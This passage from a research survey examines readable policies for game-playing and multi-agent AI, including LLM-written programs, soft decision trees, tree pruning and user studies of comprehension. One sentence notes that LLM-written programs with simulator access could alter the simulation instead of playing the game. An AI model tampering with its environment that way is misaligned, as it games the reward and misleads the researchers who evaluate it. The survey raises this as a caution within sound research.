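The main test is a match of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors. The opponents are 43 hand-written programs from past competitions, ranging from "always rock" to programs that switch between many prediction methods. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent, including predictable ones.

Hennes and colleagues report three scores. The population return is a player's average result against the 43 opponents. The population exploitability is its loss to the opponent that beats it by the most, and the aggregate score is the return minus this loss. For example, a player that wins by 100 on average and loses by 30 to that opponent has an aggregate score of 70.

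| Player | Average return | Loss to worst opponent | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, no revisions (sees summaries) | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| CSRO, linear refinement (sees code) | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve (sees summaries) | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Contextual regret minimisation, trained by self-play | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
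| Language model that predicts every throw (Gemma 3, 27B) | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

CSRO far outperforms the neural version of PSRO, which is a weak baseline because its networks did much worse than random play. A player choosing at random would score about zero on all three measures. Contextual regret minimisation, which uses no language model, had a higher aggregate score than any version of CSRO in the table. CSRO's advantage over the Gemma player is that a finished program needs no model calls, while the Gemma player needs 1,000 per match.

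Information about the opponents was essential. Programs the language model wrote without it still won by 135 on average but lost by 614 to the opponent they did worst against.

### Poker with six cards

The other game is Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with six cards and two betting rounds, played for 100 hands. It has only three test opponents: one plays a near-equilibrium strategy computed by the CFR+ algorithm, one always calls, and one folds whenever it can.

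| Player | Against CFR+ | Against "always call" | Against "always fold" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |
| CSRO, linear refinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 43.8 |
| CFR+ | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 |

The AlphaEvolve version has a higher average than CFR+ only because it wins much more from the opponent that always calls. Its small loss to CFR+ is a good sign, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how much an opponent could win by studying the programs and adapting to them. Joint performance ratios measured against fixed opponents have the same limitation.

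### How readable the programs are

One research question in *Code-Space Response Oracles* is whether its programs are "demonstrably more interpretable" than neural policies. The evidence is Hennes and colleagues' own reading of the best programs, which they did not test on other people. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which describes programs that choose scheduling rules, likewise argues that its programs are readable and leaves human studies to future work.

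The best rock-paper-scissors program is about 340 lines long and combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. Each predictor's score shrinks by 1.5 per cent per throw and rises by 1 after a correct prediction. The predictors vote on the opponent's next move, with each vote weighted by the fifth power of the predictor's score, and the program plays the move that beats the one with the highest total.

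A reader can understand the program in outline from these rules. A predictor that is always right ends up with about three times the score of one that is right a third of the time, so its vote counts about 3⁵ = 243 times as much. It can outvote the 31 others even if they all disagree with it. But when several predictors do about equally well, predicting the next throw would require a person to update 32 scores and many tables of past moves, which is impractical to do by hand.

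The comments in the code are less reliable than the code. They describe one predictor as the most critical, and it is supposed to work out how the opponent is predicting the program's moves. It does this by assuming that the opponent uses whichever of five methods currently works best for the program. For one of the five, however, the printed code looks up the last move in the wrong format, finds nothing and casts no vote. The comments in the best poker program describe a strategy controlled by a single "bravery" parameter, but the code has no such parameter.

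The poker program also allows a check on Hennes and colleagues' explanation. They write that against an opponent who always calls, it raises only with very strong hands. Let e be the estimated chance of winning, P the pot, c the cost of calling and r the size of the raise. The program values a call at e(P + c) − c. If the opponent is certain to call, it values a raise at e(P + c + 2r) − (c + r). The difference is

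r(2e − 1),

which is positive whenever e is above 0.5. The program therefore raises with any hand it considers more likely than not to win. Nobody could check a neural policy this easily, which is a real advantage of code. But the advantage depends on someone reading the code itself and not just a description of it.

CSRO's final player is a mixture that may use more than one program, so a complete reading has to cover all of them.

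### Why opponents are easier than teammates

These experiments involve two players with opposite interests, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result whatever the opponent does. A player can therefore prepare alone. Teammates have no such guarantee, because each agent in the earlier two-target task can follow a good plan and the team still fails if the plans differ. Hennes and colleagues say their method transfers directly to other kinds of games, but for teams it would also need a way to make the agents settle on the same plan.

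*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop for a two-player wrestling game. A new program joins the pool once it wins 60 per cent of its matches against programs already there. After 20 rounds, the final program beat random play and three programs from simpler prompting methods in every match. It was also the longest of the five. The paper does not compare it with a trained network and leaves cooperative games to future work.

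### One program for the whole team

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) avoids conflicting plans by giving every agent the same program. A language model writes a function that takes the full state of the environment and an agent's number, and returns that agent's action. All ten agents run this function, and the model revises it three times based on the results.

One of the two environments is Cleanup, in which apples grow only if a nearby river is clean enough. An agent earns 1 for each apple and pays 1 each time it uses its cleaning beam, so each would prefer the others to clean. One generated program assigns the work with four thresholds:

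- Agent 0 cleans when waste covers more than 15 per cent of the river.
- Agent 5 joins in above 20 per cent, agent 1 above 40 per cent and agent 6 above 45 per cent.
- The other six agents never clean.

A reader can work out that agents 0 and 5 clean when waste covers 30 per cent of the river. The agents don't have to predict who will clean, because they all apply the same rule to the same number.

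In the other environment, Gathering, the agents collect apples that grow back after 25 steps. The best programs divide the map into territories, giving each cell to the agent with the shortest path to it and breaking ties by agent number. All ten agents calculate the same full map of territories, and each looks for apples in its own, so they agree on who should collect which apple without exchanging messages. Separately trained trees have to learn this kind of agreement, and IVIPER's often failed to.

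The solution requires every agent to run the same code, know its own number and see the full state. If agent 3 is closest to an apple but agent 7 can't see agent 3, agent 7's map may assign the apple to agent 7, and both agents will go for it. The trees in the VIPER family have to work without seeing the full state. Gallego's programs therefore solve an easier coordination problem, and they could not replace agents that have only local sensors. Programs with direct access to a simulator also need safeguards, because they could change the simulation instead of playing the game.

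In a follow-up paper, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), Gallego acknowledges that having the agents share one function turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem. The agents cooperate because the program assigns them jobs, not because cooperation is in each agent's interest. The paper adds a coding agent that rewrites the language model's prompts, feedback and helper functions to serve a chosen goal.

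When the goal in Cleanup was the highest total reward, the programs gave some agents permanent cleaning duty. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing them, the team earned 3.20 per step, but the worst-off agent lost 211 over the episode. When the goal was to help the worst-off agent, it gained 290 and the team still earned 3.16. These programs rotated the cleaning with a rule like this one:

agent i cleans if (i + ⌊t / 50⌋) mod 10 < 2.

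Here t is the current step, ⌊t / 50⌋ is t / 50 rounded down, and "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. Agents 0 and 1 clean for the first 50 steps, agents 9 and 0 for the next 50, and agents 8 and 9 for the 50 after that. A reader can work out from this one line that each agent has 200 steps of cleaning duty over 1,000 steps, so the rule shares the work equally.

Neither paper compares its policies with those of a neural team. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the best programs earned 2.75 per step in Cleanup, while a simple learner that stores its Q-values in a table earned −0.16. This result doesn't show how the programs would compare with a well-trained network.

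### Partners with different programs

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) drops the shared program. A language model writes one agent's program after reading its partner's, then does the same for the other agent. This method quickly found the best joint choice in three small games where both players pick one of three actions. In a task where two agents must collect food together, results rose and fell from step to step, so Lin and colleagues kept the best pair of programs found. The method also needs readable code from the partner, which a human or a neural network cannot provide.

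*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy in which one tree predicts what the partner will do and another chooses the agent's action. A reader can therefore see whether a bad action came from a wrong prediction or a bad response to a correct one. In the cooking game Overcooked-AI, the trees scored 35.4 per cent higher than the average of the methods they were compared with, but that figure doesn't show whether they beat the best of those methods.

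Coordination is harder when the partner's program comes from a separate run and has its own conventions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) studies this case in the card game Hanabi and a newer version of Overcooked. A coding agent has two hours to write a policy, which then plays with independently written partners without further calls to the language model.

### Trees that learn by gradient descent

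Trees can also be trained directly, but gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, does not work on ordinary (hard) trees. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters by small amounts in the direction that improves performance. In a hard tree, a tiny change to a threshold usually sends every observation down the same branch as before, so it doesn't reveal which direction is better.

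A soft tree avoids this by sending each observation both ways in different proportions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MIXRTs*, use such trees for teams. Each node calculates the share that goes left as

p = σ(w·o + v·h + b),

where o is the agent's observation and h contains numbers carried over from the previous step, which serve as memory. The weights w and v and the constant b are learned, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Every leaf contributes to the result in proportion to the share that reaches it.

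This is harder to follow. Suppose, for example, that a tree with four leaves sends 60 per cent left at the top node, then 70 per cent of what reaches the left-hand node and 20 per cent of what reaches the right-hand node.

| Leaf | Share that reaches it | Value of the leaf | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Left, right | 0.18 | −3 | −0.54 |
| Right, left | 0.08 | 0 | 0.00 |
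| Right, right | 0.32 | −2 | −0.64 |

The total is −0.34, so if a positive total means "attack" and a negative one means "retreat", the agent retreats. In a hard tree, the path to a single leaf fully explains an action, but here a person who followed only the most likely path would reach the leaf with value 2 and wrongly predict an attack.

The policies in *MIXRTs* are also much larger than this example. The agents share 32 trees of depth three, with 224 tests, and every test weighs all the features. An observation in the smallest StarCraft battle has at least 29 features, so the tests contain about 6,500 weights for the observation alone. Another 16 trees combine the agents' Q-values during training. Liu and colleagues point out that their method has fewer parameters than several neural methods, but VDN, which is also neural, has fewer still in six of the eight battles for which they give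 figures.

The soft trees perform about as well as neural networks. In three hard StarCraft battles, they won 72, 84 and 85 per cent of games, compared with 74, 82 and 76 per cent for VDN. Deeper trees did better, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they are harder to interpret.

Liu and colleagues calculate which features matter most at each step, but a reader cannot always ignore the rest. In a battle of five marines against six, setting the least important 5 per cent of features to zero reduced the win rate from 63 to 49 per cent. Participants in the paper's user study rated only the weights that show how much each agent contributes to the team. The researchers did not ask them to follow a tree, because there were too many features.

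One remedy, used by some single-agent methods, is to turn a soft tree into a hard one after training. The hard tree may act differently from the soft tree it copies, so fidelity is again a problem.

### Direct training or distillation

Direct training optimizes the readable policy for reward, so no return is lost in copying a network. The policy may still earn less than a network would have. Measuring that gap requires training a network separately, whereas distillation already provides the expert's return for comparison. Of the studies above, *MIXRTs* has the most convincing neural baselines, but its policies are the hardest to read.

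A neural teacher also makes a small tree easier to train, because it can label any situation the tree reaches and its Q-values show which mistakes matter. Without a teacher, soft trees can be trained with gradients, but they are harder to read. Language models write the policy as readable code, but they need a description of the task in words and often helper functions, such as the shortest-path functions Gallego supplied. They may also have learned good strategies for familiar games during training, as Hennes and colleagues acknowledge for rock-paper-scissors, so results could be worse in a task that nobody has written about.

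The evidence doesn't yet show which approach produces the better small policy. Liu and colleagues tested their trees in Spread, also called Cooperative Navigation. With three agents, the trees covered about 95 per cent of the landmarks, as did most of the neural methods. Chen and colleagues measured distances and collisions in their HYDRAVIPER experiments, so the results are not comparable. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same observations, measure of success and limit on the number of tests and weights.

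Direct training cannot replace distillation when the goal is to explain a team of neural policies that already exists. If a city wants to know why its neural traffic lights keep one side street waiting, training a new readable controller may show a better way to run the junction, but it won't explain the old controller's decisions. A tree distilled from the old controller can explain them to the extent that it reproduces that controller's behavior.

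## What people can read: tests of tree size and comprehension

Many of the methods above keep trees shallow so that people can read them, but their developers rarely tested whether people could. How hard a tree is to read depends on what the reader wants to find out. Some questions take far more reading to answer for a team than for one agent.

### Leaves and combinations of leaves

A full tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, so a team of n agents with such trees has n × 2^d leaves. However, each agent can be at any of its leaves while its teammates are at any of theirs, so the team has (2^d)^n = 2^(nd) combinations of leaves. This table gives the numbers for three agents.

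| Depth of each tree | Tests to reach one action | Leaves in one tree | Leaves in all three trees | Combinations of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 48 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 192 | 262,144 |

Following one decision is the easiest task and takes at most four comparisons in a tree of depth four. Doing so for all three agents takes at most twelve, and the reader needs each agent's private observation.

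Knowing one agent's whole policy means knowing when the agent would take a given action, such as when a traffic light would serve the side street. To work this out, the reader has to consider every leaf with that action.

Predicting what the team will do is even harder. To find out whether two agents ever head for the same landmark, a reader may have to compare every leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other. To predict several steps ahead, the reader also has to work out how the agents' actions change what each agent observes next.

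The number of combinations is an upper limit on what a reader has to check, because many combinations can't occur or lead to the same actions. A clear division of labour between agents also removes most of the work. MAVIPER's two defenders mostly tracked different targets, and a reader who notices this can predict much of what the pair will do without going through the combinations. Without such a pattern, there are soon too many combinations to check. Seven full trees of depth four, one for each traffic light in Ingolstadt, would have 112 leaves and about 268 million combinations.

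### Tracing one decision

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019), 15 people were given three policies for the cart-pole task: a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network. They worked out what each policy would do in five situations. They were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both easier to interpret and use.

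Silva and colleagues had simplified the network by removing its activation functions and making its weights binary. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The study is good evidence that trees are easier to trace than networks, but it measured only ratings and time, not how often people traced the tree correctly.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) measured how often people correctly predicted a policy's actions. In an online experiment, 231 people watched short clips of a simulated car on a motorway and predicted its next actions from five options. They made four predictions without help and four with a description of the car's policy. Each person saw the policy in one of four formats: a tree, a program of if-else statements, ordinary text, or simplified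 text with indentation. The trees came from a form with 15 boxes, enough for seven tests and eight leaves.

People got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right with the tree than with ordinary text, and about 1.3 more than with simplified text, yet they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. Tambwekar (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, describes the same mismatch between what people found usable and what helped them understand the car. Ratings of readability are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people understand.

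The best format also depended on the reader. People with little computing experience improved more with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. Some participants new to programming found the program confusing and discouraging, and one said it had made them doubt a prediction they had already made. A tree or program that an engineer finds easy to read may therefore be hard for a traffic manager.

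In *ReShap* (November 2026), Qian, Guo and Zhao tested 50 people on a decision tree that copied a neural policy for the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants answered four questions about which action the tree would choose, then rated how much they trusted it. The researchers present the answers and response times as charts and conclude that their method keeps the tree understandable to people.

The design supports only weak conclusions. Everyone read the same tree, so the study can't compare it with another size or type of policy. The published tree is also cut to depth three to make it legible, while the reported game scores come from the full tree. The questions don't seem to fit the published tree either. Its top node tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but none of the four questions gives a value for feature 13, and most of the values given are in the thousands.

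A deeper problem is that the features are 16 numbers a neural network computes from the screen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers have no explicit meaning. Someone can compare feature 13 with 0.81 and find the right action without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. A correct answer would show that the person can follow the tree, but not that they understand the policy.

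### Knowing a policy and predicting what comes next

An experiment from database research suggests that people find a decision tree much harder to use from memory than when they can see it. In *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), people sorted records into categories using patterns from a decision tree of depth seven. Their accuracy was good while they could see the patterns but fell significantly when they had to rely on memory. An operator who has to react quickly, without looking anything up, also has to rely on memory.

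*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine items for an explanation that people can understand. If each test on a path counts as one item, paths through trees of depth four and six are within this limit, but a full path through one of the drone trees of depth 15 is well beyond it. A whole tree of depth four can contain 15 tests, so someone who can follow each decision may still be unable to keep the whole policy in mind.

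Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested three levels of understanding: perception (knowing what is happening now), comprehension (knowing how the AI makes its decisions) and projection (predicting what it will do next). They showed 48 people recordings of a human and an AI teammate building a house together in Minecraft. Every two minutes, the recording stopped and the viewers answered multiple-choice questions on each level.

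Each viewer saw one version with no explanation, one with a short phrase about what the teammate was doing, and one with the teammate's decision trees and the current path highlighted. Neither explanation improved perception, since viewers could already see both players' screens. Both improved comprehension, but only the trees significantly improved projection. This makes sense because the trees, unlike the phrase, also show what would change the teammate's current action.

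Paleja and colleagues designed these trees by hand, each with a depth of two and four leaves. They did not vary the depth, and they name larger explanations as future work. The experiment therefore shows that very small trees can help people predict what an agent will do, but it does not show how large a tree can get before the benefit disappears.

### Working with a teammate that follows a tree

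A person who has to act while reading a tree has less attention to give it. In a second experiment, Paleja and colleagues had 30 people build the house with the AI teammate and measured how long it took. They divided the participants into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast each had built the house alone.

Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the trees did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already anticipate a teammate designed to be cooperative, so the explanations only distracted them. Trees that improve predictions in a test done apart from the task can be useless or harmful during the task.

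This experiment also comes closest to testing several trees at once. Half the participants saw only the tree that chose the teammate's actions, and the other half also saw a tree that the teammate used to infer what the human was doing. Experts who saw both trees were significantly slower than experts who saw one. But both trees belonged to the same agent, and the two groups had only 17 experts in total.

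Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, let people change the tree as well as read it. Fifty people played a version of the cooking game Overcooked-AI in two kitchens, with four rounds in each. They were divided into five groups of ten:

- One group could edit the teammate's tree after each round, up to a depth of four.
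- In another, the teammate retrained itself between rounds and then showed its new tree.
- A third group could see the tree, but the tree never changed.
- A fourth had the same unchanging teammate without seeing its tree.
- The last group played with a neural network.

Before any editing, the trees had only two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, yet people who saw the unchanging tree did not do measurably better than people who didn't. The policy may have been obvious after one round of play, and with ten people per group the study could easily have missed a small benefit. The leaves also gave probabilities for several actions, so even someone who understood the tree perfectly could not always have predicted the next action.

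Editing did help in the kitchen where collaboration was optional. The group that could edit scored higher than the groups with unchanging trees and improved significantly over the four rounds. People who were more familiar with decision trees improved more. Editing is a harder test than tracing because the person has to predict what a change will do. However, some of the gain could have come from trial and error.

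The neural teammate did best overall, though in that kitchen its lead over the editing group was not significant. It had also scored 295 in training there, compared with 171 for the tree, so the comparison doesn't show that people work better with networks than with equally capable trees. No group came close to the 408 points scored by a simple hand-written strategy for sharing ingredients.

None of these experiments compared trees of different depths, and participants never read the trees of several agents together. Nor did they judge whether two agents' trees would work well with each other, which is the most important question for a team. The common choice of depth four for teams is therefore based on performance, convenience and the researchers' own sense of what is readable.

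### Measuring readability without people

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers usually rely on counts instead, most often of the tree's nodes or leaves. These are easy to calculate, but a person following one decision reads only a small part of the tree.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses separate proxies for the effort of following one decision and the effort of reading a whole policy. The first is the time a computer needs to choose one action, and the second is the policy's size in bytes.

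Both measures depend on how the policy is written. A single command can run an entire neural network, and special hardware can run it very fast. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that writes out each multiplication and comparison and performs them in sequence. Without this step, policies of the same type received almost the same values even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

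The number of tests in a tree can grow much faster than its longest path. Going from depth four to depth six lengthens the longest path by half, from four tests to six, but more than quadruples the size of a full tree, from 15 tests to 63. A drone tree's longest path is at most about four times as long as a depth-four tree's, but the drone tree has about 120 times as many tests.

Kohler and colleagues applied the measures to policies from a collection of about 40,000 that they had distilled from neural experts. Trees were easier to read than neural networks when measured by computing time, but a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. They conclude that no type of policy is best for every task. The number of features was the most important predictor of both measures. This is a problem for multi-agent teams because each extra teammate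 usually adds features to every agent's observation.

The main evidence that these measures track comprehension is that they agree with earlier user studies, which found that people understand trees more easily than equations and that a model's size affects how interpretable people find it. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tests this more directly. Its participants worked out the outputs of trees, logistic regressions and neural networks by hand, first for one input and then for a changed one, and the paper relates their results to the number of operations required. This supports counting operations as a measure of how hard it is to follow one decision, but it is less informative about whether someone knows the whole policy.

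Neither measure accounts for what a tree's features mean. The *ReShap* paper also prints a tree for landing a spacecraft, again at depth three. That tree tests quantities such as vertical speed, while the Ms. Pac-Man tree tests numbered features. The two could take equally long to run and have the same size, but a reader can learn why the agent acts only from the landing tree. Both measures also give the same value for every reader, although experience with computing or with trees made a difference in two of the experiments above.

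Adding up the values for a team's trees would miss the interactions between them. A tree of depth four has up to 16 leaves. Three such trees have up to 48 leaves in total, but up to 4,096 combinations of one leaf from each tree. Kohler and colleagues suggest that measures over a whole episode may matter too, since an operator may have to read the policy repeatedly. Following three agents with trees of depth four through the 25 steps of Cooperative Navigation would take up to 300 comparisons.

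### Cutting a large tree down

Removing some parts of a tree doesn't change its behaviour. If two neighbouring leaves give the same action, one leaf can replace both and the test above them. If a branch covers only cases where a distance is at most 3, a later test in that branch for whether the distance is at most 5 always passes, so it can be removed. In the cooking study, Paleja and colleagues trained larger trees, then removed such tests and any branches that no input could reach. This left the trees with two and three leaves.

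Further cuts change the policy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, from August 2026, compares three ways of making them for single agents:

- **By depth.** Everything below a chosen depth becomes a leaf with the most common action there.
- **By impurity.** A node becomes a leaf if nearly all its training examples have the same action. The measure is 1 − Σp_k², where p_k is the share of examples with action k. A node with a 95 to 5 per cent split has an impurity of 0.095.
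- **By use.** The algorithm runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, and tries removing the least visited ones. It keeps a cut only if the reward stays high enough. If removing a batch of nodes costs too much, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

The third method needs its reward check because a rarely visited node can be crucial. The lowest reward it accepts after a cut is

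R_min = min( max(R_previous − Δ, Φ), Γ ),

where Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, Φ is the lowest reward allowed overall, and Γ is the original reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. If the previous version earned 185, the next one has to earn at least 175. Small losses can accumulate, but only down to 160.

This method did best in most of the tasks. The table shows some of its steps for a lunar-landing game with continuous controls.

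| Leaves | Reward | Share of the neural teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87 per cent of the original tree's reward with 3 per cent of its leaves. It also did better than trees with over 100 leaves. Pruning may have removed branches that fitted noise in the training data, but rewards vary so much between episodes that chance could explain part of the difference. Anyone who picks the best of many pruned versions should test it again on new episodes.

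According to the paper, leaf count is only a proxy for readability, a larger tree with clearer features may be easier to read, and user studies are still needed. Even the pruned tree has twice as many leaves as people could create in the cooking study, and three such trees would have 32,768 combinations of leaves.

For a team, the reward check would have to run all the trees together to include situations caused by their mistakes. Average reward can also stay nearly the same when pruning removes a branch that prevents a rare collision. If the tree is meant to explain a network, each pruning step that changes the tree's behaviour has to pass a test of fidelity to the network as well as the reward check.

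### Putting a path into words

A language model can describe the path behind a single decision, so the reader doesn't have to look at the tree. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested this approach in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (April 2025). They used DAgger to copy an agent's policy into a tree, then used a fixed template to turn the tests on one decision's path, from the root to the leaf, into text. They gave a language model this text, a description of the task and some examples, and asked it to explain the action.

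The main test used a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written policies, so the researchers knew the strategy behind each action. One engineer explored every room before clearing any rubble, while another cleared rubble as soon as it found some. In the same situation, both might go east for different reasons.

The language model (GPT-4) tended to assume that the engineer wanted to rescue people when it was not given the tree's decision path. In 20 ambiguous situations where the agent was exploring, the model identified the strategy in 90 per cent of cases when it had the path, and in none when it had only recorded play or no information about the policy. The path helps because it shows what the tree checked. If the tests are all about unexplored rooms and none is about rubble, the agent is probably exploring.

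Twenty-nine people then predicted an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times higher with the model's path-based explanations than with none, and about 18 times higher than with the template text alone. These figures suggest that the template text, a raw list of tests, made predictions worse than no explanation did. A path explains the current action, but the next action may depend on a different path, so the reader needs to know what the agent is trying to do. The model's explanations included this, and predictions made with them were not significantly less accurate than those made with a human expert's explanations.

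The interpretation added by the language model can also be wrong. A tree contains tests and actions but no goals, so the model has to infer any goal it attributes to the agent. Using the path reduced the number of invented facts but did not eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark false or illogical statements and found no significant relationship between the statements participants marked and those that were wrong. In interviews, some participants accepted explanations that did not match the agent's strategy because those explanations could have been true of another agent.

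*ReShap* contains a subtle example of such an error. Its language-model explanation of one Ms. Pac-Man decision describes the agent as highly certain, based on a leaf where 99.7 per cent of the training examples have the same action. That figure measures how consistently the network chose the action across the situations that reach the leaf, not how certain it was in any of them.

A written explanation of a policy can be wrong because the tree does not match the network or because the words do not match the tree. If the tree matches the network in 95 per cent of situations and the words match the tree in 90 per cent, both match in 85 to 90 per cent. A program could partly check the words against the tree by comparing each condition in the explanation with the tests on the path through the tree.

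Such a check would be especially useful for teams. Suppose agent 1 heads for a landmark and agent 2 turns away from it. A language model that sees both agents' decision paths may write that agent 2 turned away to make room for agent 1. That explanation is wrong if agent 2's path contains no test that depends on agent 1, because agent 2 would have made the same turn wherever agent 1 was going.
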